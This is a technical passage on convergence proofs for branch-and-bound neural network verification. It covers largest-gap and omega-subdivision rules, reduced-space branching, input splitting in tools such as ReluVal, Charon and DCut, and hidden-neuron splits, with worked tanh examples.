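The proof for the largest-gap rule uses the fact that envelopes are exact at the ends of an interval. Suppose that no φᵢ has a slope steeper than K, and let c be one end of the current interval of xᵢ. Then φᵢ(xᵢ) is at least φᵢ(c) − K|xᵢ − c|. This lower bound is a straight line on the interval, so it is convex, and the envelope lies on or above it. Since φᵢ(xᵢ) is at most φᵢ(c) + K|xᵢ − c|, the gap between φᵢ and its envelope at xᵢ is at most 2K|xᵢ − c|.

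Now follow an infinite path. Each cut divides an interval at x̂ᵢ, and the path keeps one part and leaves the other, of length d. The part it leaves runs from x̂ᵢ to an end of the interval, so the gap at x̂ᵢ is at most 2Kd. That gap was the largest of the n gaps, and therefore

f(x̂) − β ≤ 2nKd.

The parts left behind in any one variable do not overlap, so the lengths d along the path add up to at most W, the sum of the widths of the original intervals. Therefore d tends to zero, and so does f(x̂) − β. This makes the bounding consistent whether or not the boxes along the path shrink to a point, so by the Horst-Tuy theorem the algorithm converges if the selection is bound-improving.

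The same inequality limits the depth of the tree in verification. If the property holds with margin m, then f(x̂) is at least m, and a region needs another cut only while β ≤ 0. Each such cut shortens an interval by at least m/(2nK), so a path has at most 2nKW/m such cuts. For the two-neuron example, with two pre-activation intervals of width 2 and K = 1, this crude limit is 320 cuts.

In *Linear Programs With an Additional Separable Concave Constraint*, Kuno and Shi (2004) state the two steps as lemmas for concave functions: the cut points tend to an end of the interval, and the gap then closes. Hübner and colleagues prove convergence for continuous piecewise linear functions, also using a bound on the slope. For continuous functions without such a bound, the argument still works if we replace K|xᵢ − c| with a concave function of |xᵢ − c|.

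Continuity itself is necessary, as Falk and Soland showed with an example. To see what can go wrong, let J(0) = 0 and J(x) = 1 for x > 0, and minimise

J(x) − 2√x + y² − y²

for x in [0, 0.2] and y in [0, 1], relaxing each term separately. The minimum is 0, at x = 0. On [0, u] the envelope of J is x/u, which puts the relaxed solution at x = u² and leaves a gap of 1 − u. The left pieces end at 0.2, 0.04, 0.0016 and so on, with gaps of 0.8, 0.96 and 0.998. Meanwhile the term −y² has a gap of only 0.25, at y = 1/2, so the rule never cuts y. The lower bounds along this path are −0.45, −0.29 and −0.2516, and they tend to −0.25 instead of 0. With 0.1 added, the function is positive everywhere, but the search stalls. The gap in J stays large however close the cuts come to x = 0, and it keeps the rule away from the variable whose cuts would help.

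Falk and Soland's scheme cannot directly handle nonconvex constraints. Soland (1971), in *An Algorithm for Separable Nonconvex Programming Problems II*, extends it to constraints that require a separable, possibly nonconvex function to be at most zero. As in the first paper, the two rules for refining the partition converge under different requirements on the functions. Because x̂ now satisfies only the relaxed constraints, f(x̂) may not be the value of a feasible point. If the rule compares the gaps in both the constraints and the objective, the slope argument still shows that they all go to zero. The relaxed solutions then approach points that satisfy the true constraints, and the lower bounds become exact, but the search may never evaluate a feasible point. A network verifier avoids this problem because it can run the network on any input in the box. Networks with several hidden layers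 need the extension to nonconvex constraints because the tanh outputs of one layer enter the pre-activations of the next.

In preliminary tests by Hübner and colleagues, the largest-gap rule did better than both longest-edge bisection and a rule that cuts only at breakpoints, where a piecewise linear function changes slope or jumps. The breakpoint rule has the stronger guarantee, because the search cuts at each breakpoint at most once on a path and so finishes even with zero tolerance. Their main experiments used the largest-gap rule. On 50 network-flow problems with concave costs of 10,000 linear segments each, the search took a median of 8 seconds, against 729 seconds for the fastest integer-programming method they tried. With 10 segments, the search was slower, at 4.55 seconds against 0.26. These times compare whole methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the cutting rule.

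### The same rule on simplices

Horst replaced boxes with simplices so that a search could also minimise concave functions that are not separable. The lower envelope of a concave function on a simplex is the affine function that agrees with it at the corners. ω-subdivision cuts the simplex at the relaxed solution ω. Each new simplex has ω in place of one of the original corners, so there are up to m + 1 new simplices in m dimensions.

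The proof for boxes does not extend to simplices. On an interval, the envelope is never steeper than the function at its steepest, so if the envelope is exact at an old cut point, the gap nearby is small. But a simplex can become flat, and the affine function through its corners can then be arbitrarily steep, so the envelope may be exact at an old cut point and far too low right beside it.

Raber (1999) traces the history of ω-subdivision in *Nonconvex All-Quadratic Global Optimization Problems*. Tuy introduced it in 1964 for searches that divide the domain into cones. In 1991, Tuy proved convergence for "normal" conical algorithms, which mix ω-subdivision with bisection, and Horst and Tuy's book extended these algorithms to simplices. Whether ω-subdivision converges without any bisection remained open for a long time. Two independent proofs, one of them by Locatelli in 1997, settled the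 question for cones, and Locatelli and Raber then settled it for simplices.

Raber's thesis first treats exhaustive rules, for which the usual continuity argument proves convergence even with nonlinear constraints. For ω-subdivision alone, Raber proves that the search for the minimum of a concave function over a polytope stops after finitely many steps for every tolerance ε > 0. The proof assumes an infinite path and derives a contradiction.

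1. The true value at each ω exceeds the relaxed value there by more than ε, or the search would have discarded the region. Each new corner therefore raises the envelope by more than ε at that point. Raber deduces that some corners eventually stay fixed while the others change infinitely often, and that the simplices shrink onto the face spanned by the fixed corners.
2. This face has at least two corners. If it had only one, the path would shrink to a point and the exhaustive case would apply.
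3. Write ω as a weighted average of the corners, and let Λ be the total weight on the changing ones. Then Λ tends to zero.
4. Moving from ω to a nearby feasible point on the face lowers the relaxed value by at least σΛ for some fixed σ > 0, apart from terms that vanish faster than Λ.
5. But ω minimises the relaxation, so eventually Λ must be exactly zero and ω must lie on the face. If it is a corner, the envelope is exact there and the search discards the region. If it is not, the next cut replaces a corner that was supposed to stay fixed.

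The proof also covers some objectives that add a convex function to the concave one, and constraints that require a concave function to be at most zero. The search must then solve its convex subproblems exactly and allow a small violation of the constraints.

Step 4 fails with curved convex constraints, because the nearest feasible point on the face may be much farther away than the face. Raber's counterexample minimises −x² − y² over a region inside the triangle with corners (3, 0), (−1, −2) and (−1, 4). The region consists of the left half of the unit disc and the right half of the ellipse x²/4 + y² ≤ 1, and the minimum is −4, at (2, 0).

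The first relaxed solution is (0, 1), with a bound of −11. Of the three new triangles, the one with corners (0, 1), (−1, −2) and (−1, 4) has a bound of about −9.20, and the other two have bounds of at least −9. A lowest-bound-first search therefore cuts this triangle, at about (−0.98, 0.20) on the unit circle, and the next triangle on the path has a bound of about −9.005. This pattern continues forever, with every triangle keeping the edge from (−1, −2) to (−1, 4) and the cuts approaching (−1, 0) along the circle. The true value at every cut is −1, but the bounds stay below −9, so the search never returns to the triangles that contain (2, 0). The envelope's slope in the x direction rises from 10 to about 432 between the second triangle and the third.

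Raber repairs the rule by counting the cuts since each corner last changed. When two corners have both stayed unchanged for more than a set number of cuts, the search bisects the longest edge instead. Dickinson's flattening triangles show that repeated bisection does not by itself make the nested regions shrink to a point. Even when infinitely many bisections fail to do so, Raber's proof shows that some of the ω-cuts must approach a corner. The gap closes there because the envelope is exact at corners.

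The repaired rule converges, but it can be much slower than bisection. Raber tested both on random problems with quadratic objectives and constraints. With two variables and one constraint, the repaired rule solved 16.5 subproblems on average, compared with 29.6 for bisection. With three variables and five constraints, it averaged 294, compared with 88 for bisection. With eight variables and 16 constraints, it finished only 5 of 50 problems within 200,000 subproblems, while bisection finished them all. Raber attributes this to relaxing the constraints as well as the objective, because the relaxed solution may then have little to do with the true one.

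### Tangent lines for tanh

The envelopes of tanh are exact at both ends of every interval, so the slope argument applies to them. But bound propagation uses two lines for each neuron, and usually at least one of them is a tangent that is inexact at one or both ends. On [−1, 1], for example, the lower line −0.0546 + 0.816z is exact at z = 1 but 0.109 too low at z = −1.

The creeping cuts produce the intervals from 0 to 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/8 and so on, where tanh is concave. The chord is a valid lower line and is exact at both ends, but the upper line has to be a tangent. If it touches the curve at the midpoint, then in the limit it touches at z = 0.25 and has height 0.480 at z = 0.5, where tanh is 0.462. A gap of about 0.018 therefore remains at the cut points, however close they come to the end of the interval.

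A verifier that uses such lines needs interval widths that go to zero, because the error of a tangent line on an interval of width w is at most Mw²/2, or about 0.385w². Cutting at the relaxed solution does not ensure that the widths shrink to zero. But many solvers already move their cuts away from the ends of the interval, because a cut near an end tends to produce one very easy subproblem and one that is almost as hard as before.

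Couenne, an open-source solver for nonconvex problems, is an example. Belotti, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Branching and Bounds Tightening Techniques for Non-Convex MINLP*, describe its default cut point as

0.25 × (relaxed solution) + 0.75 × (midpoint).

This point always lies in the middle quarter of the interval. Couenne also has a setting that keeps cuts at least a fifth of the width away from each end, but it has no effect with the default weights. In the creeping example, the first two cuts would fall at 0.531 and 0.324 instead of 0.625 and 0.5125. The left piece is then [0, 0.324], where f is a straight line and the bound is exact.

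With this safeguard, each cut produces pieces at most 62.5% as wide as the original interval, so the width of any interval that the search cuts infinitely often tends to zero. If the search also always cuts the neuron with the largest gap, the gaps of the neurons it stops cutting must tend to zero too. Convergence no longer depends on the relaxation being exact at the interval's endpoints, but the verifier must recompute its bounding lines on the narrowed intervals, and its relaxed solution must satisfy the split constraints. The verifier GenBaB instead takes its cut points from a precomputed table.

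## Splitting only the input box of a smooth network

Falk and Soland's rule compares all the variables before each cut. A search can also exclude some variables from cutting in advance. This can save a lot of time, because the worst-case running time of branch-and-bound is exponential in the number of dimensions. Wechsung's *Global optimization in reduced space* (2014) describes two ways to reduce that number. The search can branch on fewer variables, or it can eliminate the dependent variables so that the solver works only with the degrees of freedom, which in a neural network are the inputs.

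With some variables uncut, the subdivision is no longer exhaustive, so convergence needs a separate argument.

### Branching on some of the variables

Let y stand for the variables that the search cuts and v for those it leaves whole. Epperly and Pistikopoulos (1997), in *A Reduced Space Branch and Bound Algorithm for Global optimization*, proved convergence for a wide class of such problems. As Kannan and Barton restate the result, the objective and every inequality constraint must have the form

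A(v) + B₁(v)·C₁(y) + … + B_q(v)·C_q(y) + D(y),

and must satisfy four conditions.

1. A and every Bᵢ are convex.
2. Every Cᵢ and D are continuous, and their relaxations become exact as the box of y-values shrinks.
3. Tight bounds on every Bᵢ and Cᵢ are available, and these bounds vary continuously with the box.
4. For each i, either Bᵢ is linear or Cᵢ is never negative.

The last condition makes every product convex in v once y is fixed, because a convex function stays convex when multiplied by a nonnegative constant and a linear function stays linear when multiplied by any constant. An equality constraint is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, so v can appear in it only linearly once y is fixed.

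Under these conditions, if the subdivision is exhaustive in y and the selection is bound-improving, every limit point of the relaxed solutions solves the problem. The proof follows an infinite path along which the y-boxes shrink to a point ȳ.

1. In each product, McCormick's relaxation gap is at most the width of the bounds on B times the width of the bounds on C, plus the largest |B| times the relaxation gap of C. The range of B need not shrink, but it is bounded, and the other factor in each term goes to zero.
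2. The relaxed solutions therefore have a subsequence that converges to a point (v̄, ȳ) satisfying the true constraints, and the lower bounds tend to the true value there.
3. No lower bound exceeds the minimum over its region, so none exceeds the minimum over the smaller limit set. Since (v̄, ȳ) belongs to that set, its value must be the minimum. This is strong consistency.

Kannan and Barton give the example of the product vy, with v in [1, 2] and y in [−ε, ε]. Its lower envelope is the larger of y − εv + ε and 2y + εv − 2ε. At v = 1.5 and y = 0, the product is 0 and the envelope is −ε/2. Halving the y-interval halves this gap, even if v keeps its full range. Halving the v-interval as well would divide the gap by four. Leaving variables uncut can thus lower the convergence order from two to one. Kannan and Barton show that this can happen to the lower bound itself, even for a smooth objective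 without constraints.

Kearfott (2005), in *Construction of Validated Uniqueness Regions for Nonlinear Programs*, notes that Epperly and Pistikopoulos's experiments showed a clear advantage, but a similar search that rigorously controlled rounding errors did not. Kearfott suggests that the second search may have lacked some of the techniques for narrowing the intervals of the uncut variables.

### How input widths control hidden widths

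If the pre-activations of a network count as uncut variables, the network does not fit the form above, because tanh(z) is not linear in z. But the inputs determine every pre-activation, so substitution turns the whole network into a single continuous function D(x) with no uncut variables v left. It remains to show that the bounds on D become exact as the input box shrinks.

Kearfott, Castille and Tyagi apply a similar idea to general formulas in *A General Framework for Convexity Analysis*. They look for a set of intermediate quantities such that, if their intervals are narrow, interval arithmetic gives narrow intervals for every other nonconvex quantity in the formula. For example, to minimise (x₁x₂ − 1)² with both variables in [−2, 2], they split only the range of the product x₁x₂, into eight pieces of length 1. A search on x₁ and x₂ for every minimiser has to cover the whole curve x₁x₂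 = 1 with small boxes, and their solver GlobSol had not finished after 50,000 boxes.

For a network, the calculation goes layer by layer. Let w be the longest edge of the input box, and let s be the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Let Rₖ be the largest sum of the absolute values of incoming weights for any neuron in layer k, and let R be the same sum for the output.

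1. A pre-activation in the first layer is a constant plus a weighted sum of inputs, so its interval has width at most R₁w.
2. The activation function stretches an interval by a factor of at most s, so the neuron's output has an interval of width at most sR₁w.
3. The next layer multiplies this by at most R₂ and then by s, and each later layer does the same with its own weights.
4. After N hidden layers, the interval for h has width at most Cw, where C = R · R_N ⋯ R₁ · s^N.

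This interval contains both the lower bound and the true minimum over the box, so the two differ by at most Cw. Under exhaustive input splitting, w tends to zero and each path converges to an input in B. Interval arithmetic is therefore strongly consistent. If the property holds with margin m, every box with w < m/C passes.

The constant can be large. In a tanh network with three hidden layers where every sum of absolute weights is 10, C is 10,000, and a margin of 0.05 guarantees success only for boxes narrower than 0.000005. With sigmoids and the same weights, C is 156. The smaller constant does not make sigmoids easier to verify, because any tanh network can be rewritten with sigmoids using tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. This doubles the weights on both sides of each neuron, which cancels the factor of 1/4.

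The guarantee also holds for tighter relaxations. The envelopes of an activation function stay within its range on the interval, so they give a bound at least as tight as the one from interval arithmetic. Bound propagation needs a separate check because a tangent line can leave that range. For tanh, a chord or tangent has an error of at most 0.385 times the square of the pre-activation interval's width, which is proportional to w. Carrying the lines back to the inputs multiplies the errors by weights and by slopes of at most 1, so the total error is at most C′w² for some constant C′.

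The error shrinks with the square of w because the hidden intervals narrow along with the input box, unlike the interval for v in the product vy. This holds only if the verifier recomputes its intermediate bounds and lines for every new box.

### The two-neuron example in four boxes

Bisecting the input interval and recomputing the envelopes on each box proves that tanh(x) − tanh(x) + 0.05 is positive on [−1, 1]. The lower bound at the root is −0.059, so the search splits the interval at 0.

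On [0, 1] the upper envelope is tanh itself and the lower envelope is the chord 0.762x. The gap between them is widest where tanh has the same slope as the chord, so 1 − tanh²(x) = 0.762 and x ≈ 0.534. The gap there is 0.488 − 0.407 ≈ 0.082, so the lower bound is 0.05 − 0.082 = −0.032. The same calculation on the smaller boxes completes the proof.

| Input box | Widest gap between envelopes | Lower bound |
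|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.109 | −0.059 |
| [0, 1] | 0.082 | −0.032 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.023 | 0.027 |

By symmetry, the left half has the same bounds, so three cuts, leaving four boxes, are enough. Cutting only at −0.5 and 0.5 would leave three boxes, with bounds of 0.027, 0.032 and 0.027, but bisection has to cut at 0 first.

Bound propagation also needs four boxes if it uses the chord on one side of the curve and the tangent at the midpoint on the other. Its bounds are −0.044 on each half, and 0.032 and 0.026 on the two quarters to the right of 0. Interval arithmetic also proves the property, but it needs 48 boxes with bisection, because a box passes only if tanh rises by less than 0.05 across it.

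The difference grows as the margin shrinks. If the constant is 0.0005 instead of 0.05, 32 boxes of width 1/16 are enough for the envelopes. Interval arithmetic needs more than 3,000, because tanh rises by 1.523 over the whole interval and by less than 0.0005 on each box that passes. Wechsung uses the term "cluster problem" for cases where branch-and-bound visits a large number of boxes near a minimum. The constant function is an extreme case because every input is a minimiser.

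### Cutting inputs compared with cutting everything

In *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018) compared two formulations of problems that contain trained tanh networks. In the reduced-space formulation, the network's inputs are the only variables given to their solver, MAiNGO, which computes the relaxation by passing the envelopes of tanh through the layers. In the full-space formulation, the values inside the network are also variables, and the network's equations become constraints.

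They ran both formulations with the same solver and the same envelopes on three problems. The first is to minimise the output of a network with 47 hidden neurons that approximates "peaks", a test function with several local minima. The second is to choose the conditions for a fermentation, and the third is to divide an air flow between two compressors, each modelled by a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons.

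| Problem | Reduced-space variables | Reduced-space run | Full-space variables | Full-space run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks | 2 | 0.44 s, 207 iterations | 101 | 84.19 s, 1 iteration |
| Fermentation | 3 | 0.11 s, 57 iterations | 13 | 0.59 s, 157 iterations |
| Compressors | 1 | 0.23 s, 81 iterations | 97 | unfinished after 100,000 s and 846,124 iterations |

Both formulations converge in theory. MAiNGO bisects the longest edge, which exhaustively subdivides whichever variables it branches on, and the relaxations become exact as the boxes shrink. The unfinished compressor run is therefore evidence about speed and does not show that the search stalled.

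The figures also do not isolate the effect of branching on fewer variables. On the peaks problem, the full-space run finished after one iteration, so its 84 seconds went into processing one large region. The reduced-space run made many more cuts but processed each region in about two milliseconds.

The choice of solver and relaxation also matters. The commercial solver BARON works in the full space and did not support tanh, so Schweidtmann and Mitsos rewrote tanh with exponentials in four equivalent ways. BARON solved the compressor problem in 25 seconds with one but did not finish within 100,000 seconds with any of the other three.

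The search can be slow even with few inputs. Schweidtmann and Mitsos's largest problem optimises a chemical plant that produces cumene, modelled by 14 networks with 10 to 20 neurons each. The reduced-space formulation has 5 variables, compared with 794 in the full-space formulation. After 100,000 seconds and 5.7 million iterations, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was still about 8 × 10¹⁰. Replacing the local search for good solutions with a single evaluation at the centre of each box allowed 12.9 million iterations and reduced the gap to about 10⁵, still far above the tolerance of 10⁻⁴ used for the compressors. BARON never improved its initial lower bound, and they did not try the full-space formulation in MAiNGO.

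For peaks networks with 20 neurons per layer, the reduced-space running time grew roughly exponentially as the number of hidden layers rose from one to six, whereas single-layer networks with up to 700 neurons took less than 10 seconds. The growth with depth fits the width argument, in which each additional layer multiplies the constant C by another factor.

### ReluVal and Charon

Early verifiers based on input splitting used similar arguments for ReLU networks, whose activation function max(0, z) also has slope at most 1. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, introduced ReluVal, which bounds the output with interval arithmetic and bisects the input box whenever the bound is inconclusive. Their termination argument rests on a constant L such that, for every box X,

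width of the output interval ≤ L · width of X.

They illustrate the problem with a network that computes 2x − x. On [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] instead of [0, 1] because it treats the two terms as independent, as a relaxation does in the two-neuron example. On an interval of width w, the result has width 3w, so L = 3. ReluVal reduces such errors by carrying linear expressions in the inputs through the layers where it can, so 2x − x simplifies to x.

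Wang and colleagues conclude that repeated bisection reduces the width of the output range to any desired precision in finitely many steps. This is enough to decide every property with a positive margin, provided that all the input widths shrink. ReluVal uses gradients to estimate which input has the greatest influence on the output and bisects that one, which may not be the longest edge of the box. The conclusion therefore also requires that every input that still matters is eventually bisected again.

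Bisecting the longest edge infinitely often on every path makes the subdivision exhaustive, whatever other cuts the search makes. If the longest edge on some path always stayed above a length δ > 0, each of these bisections would halve an edge longer than δ, and the other cuts cannot lengthen any edge. But each of the n edges can be halved only finitely many times before it falls below δ, so the path could contain only finitely many longest-edge bisections. This does not guarantee exhaustiveness for simplices, as Dickinson's flattening triangles show, because cutting one edge of a simplex can create a new long edge.

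Charon, the verifier in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), also cuts only inputs but learns where to cut. On each region, it first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property using a bounding method selected by a learned policy. If the proof fails, another learned policy selects an input coordinate and a cut point, which need not be the midpoint. In one example, Charon cuts an edge from 0.3 to 0.7 at 0.42. Training adjusts both policies to solve a set of sample problems quickly.

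Charon guarantees δ-completeness, meaning that the search ends either with a proof or with an input at which h is at most a chosen δ > 0. The width argument explains why this is attainable even when the margin is zero. Suppose Charon evaluates h at some point of a box. If the value is δ or less, the search ends at that point. If the value is above δ and the box's longest edge is shorter than δ/C, the lower bound on the box is positive and the box passes. Every sufficiently small box is therefore decided, but the learned cuts must produce such boxes. Creeping cuts or a neglected coordinate would break the argument, and regular longest-edge bisections would restore it.

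### Cutting inputs along hyperplanes

Charon's cuts are all parallel to the sides of the box because its bounding methods cannot represent the pieces left by an arbitrary hyperplane. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) removes this restriction for ReLU networks in a tool called DCut.

The motivating example is a network that computes max(x, y) on the unit square as x + max(0, y − x). The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1. Bisecting the inputs never finishes, because on the square where both inputs lie between 1 − δ and 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 + δ/2, which is above 1 for every δ > 0. The bounds still converge to the true maximum of 1, so the search fails only because the property holds with zero margin.

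DCut instead cuts the square along the line y = x. Within each of the two triangles, y − x does not change sign, so the network is linear there and one cut is enough.

In general, DCut chooses a hidden neuron whose pre-activation z may be positive or negative and computes two linear functions of the inputs that bound z from below and above. It then divides the region into three parts.

- Where the lower function is nonnegative, z is nonnegative and the neuron outputs z.
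- Where the upper function is nonpositive, z is nonpositive and the neuron outputs 0.
- In between, the sign of z remains unknown.

To bound the network on such a part, DCut rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, then encloses the part in a box in the new coordinates. This box can be larger than the part. In the example, the upper bound in the rotated coordinates is still 1.5, and the proof succeeds only when DCut returns to the original coordinates and uses the sign it has established.

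These regions need not shrink to points. In the example, the search ends with two triangles that have the same diameter as the original square. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the two linear functions coincide for every neuron, so the middle part has no interior and each cut settles one neuron permanently. Once all are settled, the output is linear on the region, and a linear program can find the output's exact minimum there.

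Deeper networks lack this guarantee, and Hjort and Rezine state that DCut may not terminate. A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives

max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.1x,

with x in [−1, 1] and the two maxima coming from separate neurons. The true pre-activation is 0.1x, but the linear functions that enclose it are 0.1x − 0.5 and 0.1x + 0.5. The lower one is negative and the upper one positive on the whole interval, so the middle part is the entire region. A heuristic that kept choosing this neuron would make no progress, although cutting at x = 0 for one of the first-layer neurons would resolve the problem.

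Knowing the sign of z is not enough for tanh networks, because tanh is curved on both sides of zero. Hyperplane cuts could still help if the search also periodically bisected the longest edge of the smallest box around each region. Other cuts never enlarge that box, so the safeguard described for ReluVal applies and the regions shrink to points.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. DCut analysed fewer regions in 93.5% of the cases. In one case, it verified 17,532 regions where ReluVal verified 621,592. But it was faster in only 11.6% of the cases, because it solves linear programs to find the new cuts and boxes.

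### Many inputs

Kearfott points out that halving every edge of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ boxes. That is 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten-digit image, where a proof is feasible only if most of the box can be verified without such fine cuts.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes current verifiers as using both input splits and hidden splits. For ReLU networks with many inputs, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) favors hidden splits as more effective. A single hidden split can constrain a combination of hundreds of inputs, although the number of regions can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

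## Splitting hidden neurons with a linear program over the whole network

General solvers for nonconvex problems have long used splits similar to those on hidden neurons. Couenne, as Belotti and colleagues describe it, adds a variable, defined by an equation, for every operation in a formula. It treats original and added variables alike for most purposes and can branch on either. In a network, every pre-activation becomes a variable with its own interval, which the search can split in the same way as an input's interval.

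Couenne also gives repeated expressions a single shared variable. In the two-neuron example, the two tanh(x) terms would then cancel before any split. But this works only because the expressions are identical. If the second neuron received 1.001x, the function would still be almost constant, but the solver would need two variables. We therefore keep the neurons separate.

### The program for one region

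For each hidden neuron i, let zᵢ be its pre-activation, aᵢ its output and [lᵢ, uᵢ] the current interval of zᵢ. The network's output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The lower bound β on a region is the smallest value of the network's output over all x, z and a that satisfy four groups of constraints.

1. The inputs x lie in the box B.
2. Every pre-activation equals its constant plus its weighted sum of inputs, or of outputs from the layer before.
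3. Every aᵢ lies between a lower and an upper relaxation of tanh at zᵢ, both built on [lᵢ, uᵢ].
4. Every zᵢ satisfies lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ. These inequalities include all the split constraints on the path from the root.

The affine layers are exact, and only the activations are relaxed. If each relaxation consists of finitely many straight lines, the resulting problem is a linear program. Shmuel and Katz (2026) write out such a program for arbitrary activation functions, with linear lower and upper bounds on each activation, in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*.

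More lines give a tighter program. Couenne starts with tangents at several points of the interval, solves the program and adds a line that cuts off the solution, if it finds one. Once the solution lies between the envelopes, no valid line can exclude it, and the solver has to branch. The numbers below are computed with the envelopes themselves, which the lines approach as more are added.

Let x̂, ẑ and â be the solution of the program. It satisfies every affine equation, but âᵢ may differ from tanh(ẑᵢ). The distance between them is the relaxation gap of neuron i. If all the gaps are zero, the solution contains exactly the values the network computes on input x̂, and β = h(x̂). If the program has no solution, the search discards the region.

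### Long regions with tight bounds

Hidden splits need not shrink the regions to points. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let two neurons both receive z = x₁ + x₂, with output

h = tanh(z) − tanh(z) + 0.05.

Every hidden split restricts only the sum x₁ + x₂. Repeated cuts around z = 0 produce strips that shrink to the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). This segment is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 long, so the subdivision is not exhaustive in the inputs. Moving along it raises one input by as much as it lowers the other, so no pre-activation changes. The segment therefore lies along a null direction of the first layer.

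The lower bound still becomes positive, because the output depends on the inputs only through z. When both neurons have the same interval of width w, each envelope has an error of at most 0.097w², so the lower bound is at least 0.05 − 0.194w². For w = 0.5, this is a positive 0.0015. Eight strips of that width cover all values of z from −2 to 2, and the two that touch z = 0 are still 2.83 long.

Covering the square with input boxes that narrow z to the same width takes 64 square boxes with sides of 0.25. With n inputs, it takes 4n strips or (4n)ⁿ boxes, so ten inputs need 40 strips or about 10¹⁶ boxes. However, a search by hidden splits also has to deal with regions where the constraints on the two neurons conflict.

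A network always has null directions when it has more inputs than first-layer neurons. With 784 pixels and 100 first-layer neurons, an image can change in at least 684 independent directions without affecting any pre-activation.

### A sufficient condition

Because the regions may stay long, the convergence proof has to use the solutions of the linear program instead of the regions' diameters.

Suppose h has a positive minimum m over B. If the lower bounds along an infinite path are never positive, then the relaxation gaps at the program's solutions cannot tend to zero along that path.

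1. Take the solutions x̂, ẑ and â for the successive regions on such a path. They all lie in one bounded set, because B is bounded, the root intervals limit the pre-activations and the relaxations limit the outputs. A subsequence therefore converges to some x̄, z̄ and ā.
2. The limit x̄ lies in B, because B is closed. The affine equations hold for every solution, so they also hold in the limit.
3. The gaps tend to zero and tanh is continuous, so āᵢ = tanh(z̄ᵢ) for every neuron. The limit is therefore an exact run of the network on x̄.
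4. The output of this run is the limit of the lower bounds, which are all at most zero. Hence h(x̄) ≤ 0, which contradicts h(x̄) ≥ m > 0.

It is enough for the gaps to tend to zero along a subsequence of the path. The argument applies to any continuous activation function.

The same limit also establishes strong consistency. Every solution after a split satisfies that split's constraint, so x̄ satisfies every split constraint on the path and belongs to X∞. X∞ is therefore nonempty for every infinite path. The lower bounds converge to h(x̄) along the subsequence and never exceed the minimum of h over X∞, so h(x̄) equals that minimum.

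### Midpoint cuts of the neuron with the largest gap

Falk and Soland's largest-gap rule splits the interval of the neuron with the largest relaxation gap at the linear program's solution. The rule meets the condition if it splits the interval at its midpoint.

The network has finitely many neurons, so after some step on an infinite path the rule cuts only neurons that it cuts infinitely often. The width w of the interval being cut therefore tends to zero. The gap of that neuron is at most 0.097w² with envelopes, or 0.385w² with a single tangent or chord on each side, so it also tends to zero. Because the rule cuts the neuron with the largest gap, all the other gaps tend to zero too.

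The proof requires a new relaxation only for the neuron that was split. The other neurons can keep the lines built from their stored intermediate bounds. The proof also requires the linear program to include the split constraints, because a relaxation built on [lᵢ, uᵢ] limits the gap only while ẑᵢ lies in that interval, and without the constraints ẑᵢ can lie outside it.

Some neurons may never need a cut. If zᵢ ranges from 5 to 9, the interval is 4 wide, but tanh varies by less than 0.0001 on it. A rule that always halves the widest interval would also converge, because it would shrink every interval to a point, but it would use cuts on neurons like this one.

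The gaps also limit the depth of the search tree. Let g be the largest gap, and compare the program's solution with an exact run on x̂. The outputs of the first layer differ by at most g. Each later layer k multiplies the difference by at most Rₖ, its largest sum of absolute incoming weights, and adds at most g. With R as the same sum for the output, this gives

h(x̂) − β ≤ D · g, where D = R · (1 + R_N + R_N·R_{N−1} + … + R_N⋯R₂).

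The bounding is therefore also consistent if the search evaluates the network at x̂. If the property holds with margin m, then g ≥ m/D in any region with β ≤ 0. The next interval the rule cuts is then at least √(m/(0.097D)) wide, which limits how many times the rule can cut each neuron on a path.

For the two-neuron example, D = 2 and this width is 0.51. The rule can cut intervals of width 2 and 1 but not of width 0.5, so a path contains at most two cuts of each neuron. For a tanh network with three hidden layers, inputs between −1 and 1, every sum of absolute weights equal to 10 and a margin of 0.05, D is 1,110 and the width is about 0.0215. No pre-activation interval is wider than 20, so ten cuts per neuron are enough to get below that width. With 30 neurons, however, a path could have 300 cuts and the tree could have 2³⁰⁰ regions, so the guarantee is finite but has no practical use at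 that size.

### Contradictory splits

If no input satisfies the split constraints on first-layer neurons, the linear program detects this immediately, because the pre-activations in that layer are exact linear functions of the inputs. In deeper layers, detecting this may require further splits.

Suppose a second-layer neuron receives y = tanh(x) − tanh(x) from two first-layer neurons, with x in [−1, 1]. Since y is always 0, no input satisfies the split constraint y ≥ 0.055. The linear program still has a solution, however, because the envelopes allow y to reach 0.109. Cutting both first-layer neurons at 0 lowers this maximum to 0.082, which still satisfies the constraint. Another cut at 0.5 or −0.5 lowers it to 0.023, so the program becomes infeasible and the search discards the region.

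When the margin is positive, this always happens after finitely many cuts under the largest-gap rule. The depth limit relies only on h(x̂) ≥ m for an input x̂ in B. This input need not satisfy the split constraints, so the limit also applies to empty regions.

### The two-neuron example with hidden splits

In the two-neuron example, the program has the equations z₁ = x and z₂ = x and minimises a₁ − a₂ + 0.05. At the root the minimum is −0.059. Splitting neuron 1 at 0 raises the bound to −0.032 for z₁ ≥ 0 but leaves it at −0.059 on the other side, where the upper envelope of neuron 2 is still loose.

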